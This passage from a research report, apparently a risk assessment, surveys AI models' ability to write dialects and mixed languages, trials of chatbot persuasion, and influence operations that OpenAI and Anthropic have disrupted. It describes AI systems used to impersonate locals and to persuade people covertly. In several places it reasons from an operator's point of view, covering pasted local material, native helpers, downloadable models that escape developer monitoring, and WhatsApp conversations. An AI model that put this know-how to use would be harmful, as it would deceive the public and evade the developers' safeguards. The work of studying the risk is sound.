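| Target variety | Asked for "Arabic" | Asked for the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |

Naming the dialect in the prompt helped a great deal, which means the model could write more Egyptian Arabic than it did by default. Several other models kept writing standard Arabic even when the prompt named a dialect.

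Human raters who read 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's Egyptian sentences gave them 96.0 out of 100 for dialect and 96.3 for accuracy, although a score of 23.6 would normally suggest a poor translation. Dialects have no fixed spelling, so a good translation can share few exact words with the single reference translation it is scored against. The low Moroccan and Tunisian scores are therefore hard to interpret, and may reflect bad dialect, unusual spelling or both.

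The human ratings also show that a model can score high for accuracy and low for dialect. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, scored 93.0 for accuracy in Egyptian and 36.4 for dialect. Readers would have understood its messages but recognised few of them as Egyptian. Jais 2 70B, built specifically for Arabic, scored 98.5 for dialect. Jon and colleagues warn that some models' training data may have included the test sentences.

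Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues explain in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) that even models specialised in Arabic can produce too much standard Arabic, because dialect text is scarce in their training data too. These models sometimes blend several dialects in one reply, which few real speakers would do.

Even the strongest models have trouble keeping to one country's dialect. For *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) worked with 26 native speakers to produce 3,471 short conversations from 13 countries, each in standard Arabic and in the local dialect. In one test, models had to add a reply in a particular country's dialect, and software then identified the dialect of each reply. The identified dialect matched the target for 45.4 per cent of GPT-5's replies and 50.5 per cent of those from Google's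 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the small downloadable models scored below 20 per cent.

The software probably makes the leading models look worse than they are. It recognised only 71.8 per cent of GPT-5's standard Arabic replies as standard Arabic, and a short sentence could often come from any of several neighbouring countries. On a separate translation test, a tool that measures how far a text departs from standard Arabic gave GPT-5's output the same average score as the native speakers' versions. GPT-5 therefore writes dialect when asked, but not always the right one. A Jordanian might take its "Jordanian" for the dialect of another Arab country and so doubt someone who claimed to be local.

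The study also used GPT-5 to score the quality of the translations, but these scores deserve little weight. GPT-5 gave its own translations into dialect 4.53 out of 5 and the native speakers' versions 3.86. The native speakers may have stayed too close to the standard Arabic originals, as Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge, but a model's bias toward its own writing would explain the gap equally well.

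Models also drift toward the standard language with Sylheti, which is spoken in north-eastern Bangladesh and is close enough to standard Bangla for models to confuse the two. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) found that every model tested translated better into standard Bangla than into Sylheti. On a word-matching scale from 0 to 1, the best score was 0.49 into Bangla and 0.36 into Sylheti. Variable spelling may account for part of that gap, but in the sample translations the models replaced Sylheti words, verb endings and particles with standard ones.

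Models also tend to do worse on dialects that are further from the standard language. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques for Bengali Standard-to-Dialect Machine Translation* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a BLEU score of 18.9 for the dialect of Comilla but only 4.7 for that of Chittagong, which speakers of standard Bangla only partly understand. Fine-tuning can improve results for the easier dialects. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), fine-tuned models scored above 85 on the mild dialect of Barisal. An operator would therefore find it much easier to sound like a voter in Barisal than like one in Chittagong.

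### Whether readers notice

Drifting towards the standard language gives a writer away only if real people don't do it too, and in short posts they often do. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 native speakers of nine languages, all with experience in language technology, to tell machine-written text from human text. They were right 87.6 per cent of the time on average and at least 92.7 per cent of the time for Arabic news. For tweets in Arabic dialects, their accuracy fell to 50.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

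The researchers asked GPT-4o and a small Qwen model to write random tweets in four dialects and mixed them with real ones. The table shows how often the annotator judged a tweet to be written by a human.

| Dialect | Real tweets | GPT-4o tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 52.0% | 46.7% |
| Moroccan | 54.0% | 46.7% |
| Gulf | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Levantine | 69.3% | 85.3% |

In the Levantine dialect, spoken in Syria, Lebanon and neighbouring countries, GPT-4o's tweets passed as human more often than real tweets did. But this result rests on the judgments of one undergraduate, who cannot have been a native speaker of all four dialects, and on 75 tweets in each cell of the table. A Lebanese reader might have done much better on the Levantine tweets. The annotator also saw one tweet at a time, without the account's history or anything to compare it with.

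Even so, this experiment is closer to an operator's task than any translation score is. Operators post short texts, and readers judge them quickly and alone. A reader who would recognise a machine-written article may be unable to recognise a machine-written comment of twelve words, because so short a text has few chances for mistakes.

### Mixed languages

Models understand mixed speech fairly well. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite 1,000 difficult factual questions from English into mixtures of English and each of 12 other languages. Models scored about 11 per cent lower on average on the mixed versions. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, dropped from 40.1 to 36.8, losing roughly one in twelve of its correct answers.

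Producing natural mixtures is harder, and the results vary much more between languages. For each language, native speakers rated 100 of GPT-5.2's rewritten questions, in several versions, from 1 (garbled) to 5 (as if a native speaker had written it). The model did best when the prompt told it to use the other language's grammar and insert English words.

| English mixed with | Prompt asked only for natural mixing | Prompt also asked for the other language's grammar |
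|---|---|---|
| Hindi, own script | 4.76 | 4.93 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 4.31 | 4.54 |
| Bengali, Latin letters | 4.03 | 4.51 |
| Indonesian | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Urdu, Latin letters | 4.17 | 4.12 |
| Urdu, own script | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| French | 2.48 | 3.22 |
| Toba Batak (Sumatra) | 2.71 | 2.70 |

French scored low despite being one of the languages with the most training data, which shows that plentiful text does not guarantee natural mixing. The low score may also reflect strict raters. Most languages had only one rater, French had two, and nearly all were university graduates, so differences between languages could partly reflect differences between raters. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) found that the usual automatic scores for English-Spanish mixtures bore little relation to people's judgments of the text, which is why researchers still depend on human raters.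 People in that study also preferred the output of fine-tuned models to that of GPT-4o.

The raters gave GPT-5.2's Hindi high scores, but they also commented on problems with its script and tone. Indians who mix Hindi and English in messages mostly type both in Latin letters. GPT-5.2 often wrote the Hindi words in Devanagari, the script of Hindi newspapers, and the raters found no setting in which it reliably used Latin letters. Its sentences were also often more polished than the English originals. The Bengali raters noticed bookish phrases that nobody uses in conversation. A rater can give such a sentence 5 out of 5 because it is fluent and still find it odd in a WhatsApp group.

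These faults are easier to fix than missing vocabulary, because software can convert Devanagari to Latin letters and an operator can ask for a rougher style. GPT-5.2 might also do better with ordinary gossip or complaints, since the test sentences were trivia questions, such as the date of a painter's birth, which people rarely ask in mixed speech.

The 12 languages did not include Tagalog. *Batayan* (2025), a set of Filipino tests, cites research that describes Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English, as arguably the real common language of the Philippines. Indonesian and Toba Batak are both related to Tagalog, but their scores differ widely. Tagalog has much more written text than Toba Batak, so scores for its mixtures would probably be closer to the Indonesian result, but that is a guess.

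Moroccan Arabic, known as Darija, poses a similar problem because it has absorbed French, Spanish and Amazigh (Berber) influences. People write it in both Arabic and Latin letters. A Moroccan may type "How are you?" as *Kidayr?*, an example from *Jais 2* (2026). A forged comment meant to look as if it came from Casablanca would need the right amount of French and the right alphabet. Tests of Darija mainly measure comprehension, and models improve quickly on them with a little extra training. *GemMaroc* (2025) reports that a few thousand Darija examples raised a small Gemma model's score on a Darija exam by almost ten percentage points, while 1,000 were not enough. The researchers think the model had already learned much of the dialect from the web and needed only a little training to use it.

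Evidence on Nigerian Pidgin, the everyday language of tens of millions of people, is limited. In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026), a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 classified answers to a depression questionnaire by severity with 94.5 per cent accuracy, even though some were full of idiom and metaphor. In *Wazobia Eval* (2026), GPT-5.5, a newer model without special training, named the right emotion in only 7 of 16 examples. Its mistakes often involved emotions that depend on cultural context or are similar to each other. Sixteen examples are enough to show only that the task is not trivial.

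Native speakers judged a model's own writing in only one of the Pidgin studies, *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026). The 18 speakers surveyed found the Pidgin of a fine-tuned teaching model understandable and suited to its context. That is enough for a tutor, but someone impersonating a trader in Lagos would have to sound like one, which the survey did not measure.

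### Local knowledge

To pass for a local, a model must also know what locals know, and the leading models are very good on broad cultural knowledge. In another of Al Kautsar and colleagues' tests, models read a conversation about daily life, such as a wedding, and chose which of three replies fitted the culture. GPT-5 scored 94.3 per cent in standard Arabic and 94.8 per cent in dialect. Its dialect score fell only slightly, to 92.4 per cent, when the custom was specific to one country. Small downloadable models scored between 34 and 73 per cent in dialect, where random guessing would score 33. An operator who runs a small model on their own computer to avoid a company's monitoring would therefore lose much of this knowledge.

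Writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people scored models' answers about the culture of the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, from 0 to 8. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 3.56, rising to 4.44 when prompted in Igbo. Most of the others did worse in Igbo, and the average across all eight models fell from 3.14 to 2.43. All eight are fairly old or small, so today's best models would probably score higher.

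Neither test covers the local knowledge by which neighbours recognise each other, such as which bakery closed last winter or what people call the mayor. Wang and colleagues found this sort of detail missing from machine-written text in general. People named places, dates, figures and institutions, while models wrote vaguely and left out regional and religious nuance. Explaining these differences in the prompt closed the gap fully or partly in more than half of the cases, but cultural nuance was among the remaining difficulties.

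### What pasted examples and local helpers can add

Local facts are the easiest thing for an operator to supply. Anyone can paste a local news story into a prompt and ask for an angry comment about it, and the comment will name the right places. An operator may find details the story leaves out, such as the mayor's nickname, by reading the town's Facebook group for a week.

A local way of writing is harder to supply in a prompt than local facts. Bui and colleagues gave their models worked examples from the Mainz dictionary, and the best score for defining words rose only to 9.24 per cent. In the Walliserdeutsch experiment, samples of the dialect were not enough to make prompting work either. Examples seem to help most where a model already has some command of a dialect, as GPT-4.1-mini does with Egyptian, and least where it has seen almost none. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so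 an operator could paste in hundreds of genuine posts. These experiments do not show how well that would work.

The Walliserdeutsch study allowed its native speakers about a quarter of an hour per story, so 15 texts would take less than four hours to write. One native speaker could do that in an afternoon, whereas an influence operation once needed native writers every day. A model working from those texts would still write the dialect imperfectly, and its output would reflect one person's village, age and spelling. Fifty accounts that all write like one person from Visp would soon attract attention in a place where people can hear which valley a stranger comes from.

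A helper who speaks the dialect can also reject drafts that slipped into the standard language. Most drafts are probably usable in Egyptian Arabic but probably not in Chittagonian, where the helper may find it faster to write the comment without the model.

A conversation would be a harder test for an impostor than any of these studies. Nearly all of them tested single texts, and even Al Kautsar and colleagues asked for only one reply. A suspicious neighbour can ask which school a new member of the group went to, and then who taught there. The model has to invent answers that fit both the town and everything the account has said before. Here, too, a helper who grew up nearby can supply the local details the model lacks.

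Passing for a local is harder still in speech, because writing hides a speaker's accent. All of these experiments used text, but many dialects are mainly spoken, and people who rarely write theirs may still exchange voice notes or listen to local radio. Walliserdeutsch has an intonation that sets it apart from other Swiss dialects, and a synthetic voice would have to reproduce it to convince a Walliser. A helper can record the message instead, but a neighbour might recognise the voice.

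## Experiments on whether AI-written arguments change minds outside English

In English-language trials, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can shift opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and a trial in Polish found an effect of similar size. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in a low-resource language, so the belief that the same would happen in Amharic or Yoruba is an inference. A field experiment from November 2026 found that the effect almost disappeared when people chose their own topics.

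### How researchers measure persuasion

In most trials, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The minimum wage should be raised", from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to one of two groups. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while the control group reads or chats about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings. If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. News events or answering the same question twice can also change ratings, but they should affect both groups alike.

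Some studies report the share of people who end up supporting a proposal instead of the average shift in opinion. This often gives a bigger number, because someone at 45 on a 0-to-100 scale needs to move only a few points to count as a supporter. Other studies report the shift in standard deviations, which compares it with how widely opinions already vary. On many 0-to-100 opinion questions, a standard deviation is around 30 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is about 3 points.

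### Results in English

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 10.5 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8.

Reading persuades people less than conversation does. A conversation with GPT-4.5 had 52 per cent more effect than a 200-word message the model had written, which implies that the message shifted opinion by about 7 points. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* puts the effect of such messages at 2 to 4 points, about the same as messages by ordinary people. Influence operations mostly post text for people to read, so these figures are more relevant to them than the ten points for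 a conversation. The effects also fade. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained.

The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so an operator would gain little from knowing about the reader.

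People can change a survey answer without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot, and found sizeable effects on signing too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

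### The Polish trial

The best evidence from outside English comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the average gap afterwards between participants whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates.

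| Country | Participants in total | Gap with the standard instructions | Gap when chatbots had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The Polish participants chatted in Polish with either a GPT model from OpenAI or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chatbot supported Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or his rival Karol Nawrocki, and discussed the policy issue that the participant cared about most. The gap of 9.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 13.2) comes from the 523 people whose chatbots had the standard instructions. People who had talked to the chatbot for Trzaskowski were 9.5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to the chatbot for Nawrocki. The same difference for Nawrocki was 6.3 points.

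The Polish trial had no neutral control group, so its 9.9-point effect is the difference between people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. Each chatbot moved people by about half that, or 5 points, on average. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University summary, reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The 5-point and 10-point figures can both be right, because people who already backed the chatbot's candidate had less room to move.

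Using Polish seems to have made little difference to how persuasive the chatbots were, since the Polish and Canadian gaps are almost identical. The American gap is much smaller, probably because Americans had already firmly made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. One of the Polish trial's published prompts is in English and tells the model which language to use, so an operator who knew no Polish could have given the same instruction. The trial shows that chatbots can persuade people in a language other than English. However, Polish has tens of millions of speakers and a large written record online, so the trial does not show how well this works in a language with little text.

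### Trials in other languages

No one seems to have published a trial in a low-resource language. The closest is in Hebrew, which Nicholas and Bhatia class as medium-resource. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 people either read paragraphs or chat over Telegram about controversial civil policies, entirely in Hebrew, with arguments from either a language model or a person. Opinions shifted in every condition, and the model was about as persuasive as the humans, though a trial this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

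*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site joined chats about eating regular or balanced meals. Participants were easier to persuade after another AI agent in the chat had accepted the argument. An operator who controls several accounts could use the same tactic in a group chat, although people may be harder to persuade about politics than about meals.

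In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), people read an advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund in English or Spanish and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations hardly varied with who or what had written the advertisement. Readers could not reliably tell machine-written advertisements from human ones, but Spanish-speaking women who believed a machine had written theirs gave substantially less.

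Other trials took place in countries where many people speak low-resource languages, but did not necessarily test those languages. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), 250 Kenyans talked to four kinds of chatbot. Their perceptions of refugees did not change, although a chatbot that debunked false beliefs raised another refugee-related measure by 6.9 percentage points. English is an official language of Kenya and 88 per cent of the participants were under 35, so the trial provides little evidence of how older Swahili speakers would react.

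*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared how far models changed the beliefs and behaviour of participants in India, the UK and the US on public policy, finance and health. The Indian results differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas the British and American results differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Results from one country therefore may not hold in another, even leaving language aside. People in India may also be using chatbots in English rather than an Indian language. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity, most participants whose main language was Hindi said they used AI in English, while Spanish speakers mostly used it in Spanish.

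The closest thing to a trial in a low-income country is *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a registered experiment with university students in Benin around the presidential election of April 2026. It gave students a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp to test how access affects their political knowledge, attitudes and participation. According to the registration, there was almost no causal evidence on the political effects of chatbots and none from a low-income country. But the chatbot was meant to inform rather than persuade, and universities in Benin teach in French. Fon, the most widely spoken Beninese language, is one of the languages in which GPT-4o often failed to reply.

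### The argument for extrapolating

One argument for expecting chatbots to be persuasive in low-resource languages is that they persuade mainly by supplying many factual claims. A model that can state relevant claims clearly in a language should therefore persuade its speakers, even if it doesn't write like a local. The strongest models now understand Swahili and Yoruba nearly as well as English, so by this argument they should be persuasive in those languages too.

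In the Polish trial, the gap between rival chatbots fell from 9.9 to 2.2 points when the researchers told them to avoid facts. This supports the idea that claims persuade people, but the instructions also banned rationality, critical thinking and every other kind of reasoned persuasion, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from facts alone. The link that Hackenburg and Tappin's team found between claims and persuasion is also uncertain. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

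The 2026 debater study provides a more direct test. Models shifted opinions by about 14 points and champion debaters by 8.3. When the models' replies were limited to about 51 words and sent as slowly as a person would write them, their effect fell to about 10 points, the same as for debaters who had practised against the AI. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from how much text they could deliver.

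The main evidence against the claims theory comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports two experiments with 19,145 people. The first gave models the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the British experiments. These instructions helped some models slightly but hurt GPT-4.1, which won over 12.7 per cent of participants with them and 17.1 per cent with a plain instruction to persuade. Averaged across models, the instructions made no clear difference. Adding more facts therefore does not always help, though facts may still matter in every conversation.

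The best models can probably state the claims in Swahili, and less certainly in Yoruba. The task may be easier than it seems, because 51-word replies were enough to shift opinions by about 10 points. It is less clear how persuasive small downloadable models would be in these languages. Hackenburg and Tappin's team raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations about British politics, pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. An operator working in Igbo would have nothing comparable, and no one has tested whether persuasive skill learned in English carries over.

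The weakest step in applying these findings to low-resource languages concerns local knowledge. The Polish chatbots could use widely known facts, such as Trzaskowski's record as mayor and a controversy over Nawrocki's housing. A model has far less to draw on for a council election in rural Ethiopia. An operator can paste in news stories, as with the impersonation of locals, or the model can invent facts. Inventing facts might not make it less persuasive, since less accurate models were often more persuasive in the British experiments. Residents may know that a claim about their own town is false, but a claim about a distant ministry could go uncorrected for a long time in a language with few fact-checkers.

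Readers might also distrust arguments that are oddly phrased or come from an obvious outsider. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested something close to the second possibility. They had 403 American adults debate in English with GPT-4o, introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the conversation, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese model less as a social partner, yet it changed their minds about as much as the supposedly American one did. This weakens the claim that people resist arguments from outsiders. But the participants had agreed to debate a foreign product, which is different from discovering that a supposed neighbour is a foreigner, and there was no matching experiment in China.

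The effect of odd phrasing on persuasion remains largely untested, because every trial so far has used a language that models write fairly well. An experiment could settle much of the question by giving two groups the same argument in Amharic, once in clean prose and once with the mistakes a weaker model makes. In the Spanish charity study, suspicion of a machine author reduced donations, at least among women, but people in the Polish trial changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Mistakes may harm an operation more by exposing a false identity, as the wrong verb did in Finland, than by making its arguments less convincing.

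### When nobody has to listen

All of these trials paid people to attend to the argument. Nature Asia's (2025) press summary of the election experiments cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That explanation seems only partly right, since the researchers told their American participants that the AI was neutral. The payment is probably a bigger reason the effects may not carry over than the warning is.

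In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built with web search, voice and image features. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's own view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but one of them ended the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

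Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a 100-point scale. The confidence interval for this effect extends down to zero. The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

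The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, although the researchers had chosen the topic partly because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the site, but 40 per cent of the group had still seen no mention by the end.

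Lack of exposure only partly explains why the covert effect was small. If the whole effect came from the 60 per cent of participants who saw the subject mentioned, their attitudes would have shifted by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot could slip in a remark at most once in a relevant conversation, while the open version argued its case at length. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot covertly instructed to praise it, and their attitudes to social media became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations. Covert persuasion therefore works better when people have a reason to stay on the subject.

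Unlike a chatbot's owner, influence operators can argue openly about whatever they like, because they hide who is speaking rather than what the argument is. But nobody is paid to read their messages. If 100,000 people scroll past a forged comment, one in twenty reads it properly, and those readers shift by 3 points, the average shift across the audience is 0.15 points, before any of it fades. This fits with the small audiences of most operations that AI developers have reported. An operator who could shape what a popular chatbot tells its users would have a better chance of reaching people who had asked about the subject, which is why planted text in a model's training data matters.

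*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots with videos of real people arguing for a policy and found them about equally persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports the resulting estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, though traditional campaigning is still easier to scale up. Since generating a conversation costs very little, most of the chatbot's cost must come from getting people to take part, and a model that writes better Amharic does not reduce that cost.

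Private messages offer operators a way around the problem, because a person who answers a friendly stranger in a WhatsApp group has in effect agreed to a conversation. Each conversation used to take a native speaker's time, but a model could now hold hundreds at once in any language it writes well. It could avoid the long, instant replies that would reveal it as a model, since models limited to human speed and length still matched the practised debaters. Better writing in a small language could increase persuasion most in these conversations. The operator would still need strangers to answer, and it is unknown how often people in a small-language community would.

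## Operations reported by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish reports on influence operations that have used their models. In 22 operations they described between June 2025 and October 2026, most of the known output was in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, French or Persian. Five operations also used a language with less written text, such as Urdu or Bengali, and the operators were clearly outsiders to the language in only two of those.

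### What a developer can see

AI developers can see what users ask, what the model answers, and technical clues to where users are. They can therefore catch an operation while people are still planning it, whereas social media platforms usually notice one only when its posts are circulating, as Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Operators also reveal who they are in conversation. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

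Once a user copies generated text elsewhere, the developer can only search the web for it. The developer also cannot see what that user does with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian operators who had ChatGPT write a video script, cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each. They apparently meant to use the prompts in another company's video generator, but OpenAI could not confirm which one.

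People banned by one developer can move to another. In early 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial influence service, which OpenAI linked to "A2Z", a network OpenAI had removed the year before. Anthropic also found an operation in Kenya after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

Developers cannot see how their models are used when operators run them on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a rare glimpse of this kind of use. OpenAI learned of it only because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts, and teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two downloadable Chinese models.

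Such reports are also poor evidence of success, since their writers want to impress a boss or a client. Anthropic found a dashboard that credited one Malaysian official's account with millions of likes and views, but the operators had built the dashboard themselves.

The published cases are an incomplete record of influence operations. Anthropic calls its examples the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical ones. The count of languages below therefore covers only the operations that two companies caught and chose to publish.

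### The operations by language

The first 13 rows of the table are OpenAI's cases and the last nine are Anthropic's. The final column gives the operation's category on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation has spread, or a short description where there is no rating. "Not stated" means the developer did not name the language.

| Operation | Operators | Output language | Target | Reach |
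|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Prompted in Chinese | English, Chinese, a little Urdu | Taiwan, Pakistan, US | Low Three at most |
| High Five | Philippine marketing firm | English, Taglish | Philippines | Two |
| Stop News | Prompted in Russian | French, English | Africa, UK | Two |
| Nine—emdash Line | From China | English, Cantonese | Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong, US | Two |
| Trolling Stone | Prompted in Russian and English | Argentinian Spanish | Argentina | Low Four |
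| No Bell | Prompted in English, some Russian | English | Sub-Saharan Africa | Low Four |
| Fish Food | Prompted in Russian | Russian, English, Spanish | International | High Three |
| "Cyber special operations" | From China | Japanese, English and Chinese, not written with ChatGPT | Japan's prime minister, Chinese dissidents | Mostly no engagement |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Prompted in Chinese | English, Chinese | US, Chinese people abroad | One |
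| Tech and Tariffs | Prompted in Chinese | English, Chinese, Italian, Japanese | US, Taiwan, international | One |
| Burke Institute | Prompted in Russian | English, German | Western countries | Low Three |
| Dark Clark | Prompted in Russian | Mainly internal reports | Latin America | Five |
| Bogus Bylines | Prompted in Persian | English, Persian | Readers of foreign-affairs sites | Nearly 100 articles published |
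| Radio Lengo Songo | Russian speaker in Bangui | Not stated | Central African Republic | Four |
| LKM Company | French advertising agency | About 20 languages | Six continents | Two |
| Election platform | Turkish technology company | Not stated | Malaysia | Two |
| Russian state media | Four users supplying Russian outlets | Russian, Spanish, English | Moldova, Latin America, Africa | Published and broadcast |
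| Iranian institutions | Three state-aligned bodies | Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English | Iran and abroad | Three |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person in Bangladesh | Bengali | Rural Bangladesh | Three |
| Iranian exile network | Prompted in Persian | Persian | Iranians | Two |
| Kenyan tweets | One person, probably in Kenya | Not stated | Kenya | One |
| Emirati campaign | One person working for UAE officials | Not stated | Muslim Brotherhood, Sudan, UN bodies | Three |

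Urdu, Malay, Bengali, Cantonese and Taglish are the smallest languages that the developers name, though all have millions of speakers. They may not count as low-resource, especially Bengali, in which the best Claude model's exam scores are now close to its English scores. Written Cantonese is scarcer than its number of speakers suggests, because most of them write standard Chinese. By a generous definition, five of the 22 operations used a low-resource language. The true number could be as high as ten, because Anthropic does not state the language of four operations or list LKM's 20 languages.

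No African language appears by name, although six of the operations produced material for African audiences.

### Who needed help with the language

In most of the five cases, the people behind the operation probably already knew the smaller language. The clearest example is the Bengali operation, in which one person in Gaibandha District, northern Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce news favouring the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Software turned the stories into audio and video for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic counted at least 300 invented stories and 1,500 headlines.

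This operator wanted prose simple enough that "even village people understand", which is hard for models that tend towards bookish Bengali. But the operator could read every line and throw out the bad ones. Claude sped up work that a local person could have done without it.

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) likewise traced the Taglish comments to a local source, the Philippine marketing company Comm&Sense Inc. The company used ChatGPT to study posts about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words. Most praised Marcos or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels that the operation ran, and Facebook accounts posted them under real news reports.

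"Nine—emdash Line", a network that OpenAI says originated in China, requested Cantonese comments in bulk to attack figures from Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Tens of millions of people in southern China speak Cantonese, so the network may well have had someone to check the text, which makes this case harder to classify.

That leaves two operations in which models clearly wrote text in a smaller language for outsiders. In one, the Iranian institutions turned government bulletins into tailored content in six languages, including Urdu and Malay, and planned to extend this to 20. Anthropic based its Category Three rating on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which were on an Iranian messaging service and other platforms. Anthropic does not report whether anyone read the Urdu or Malay text.

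OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation posted a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators then generated hundreds of short comments in English and Urdu so that viewers would think many people were shocked. They took little care over the accounts' apparent identities, which can undermine even well-written Urdu. An account with a Korean name posted one of the Urdu comments.

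### Small-language communities reached in bigger languages

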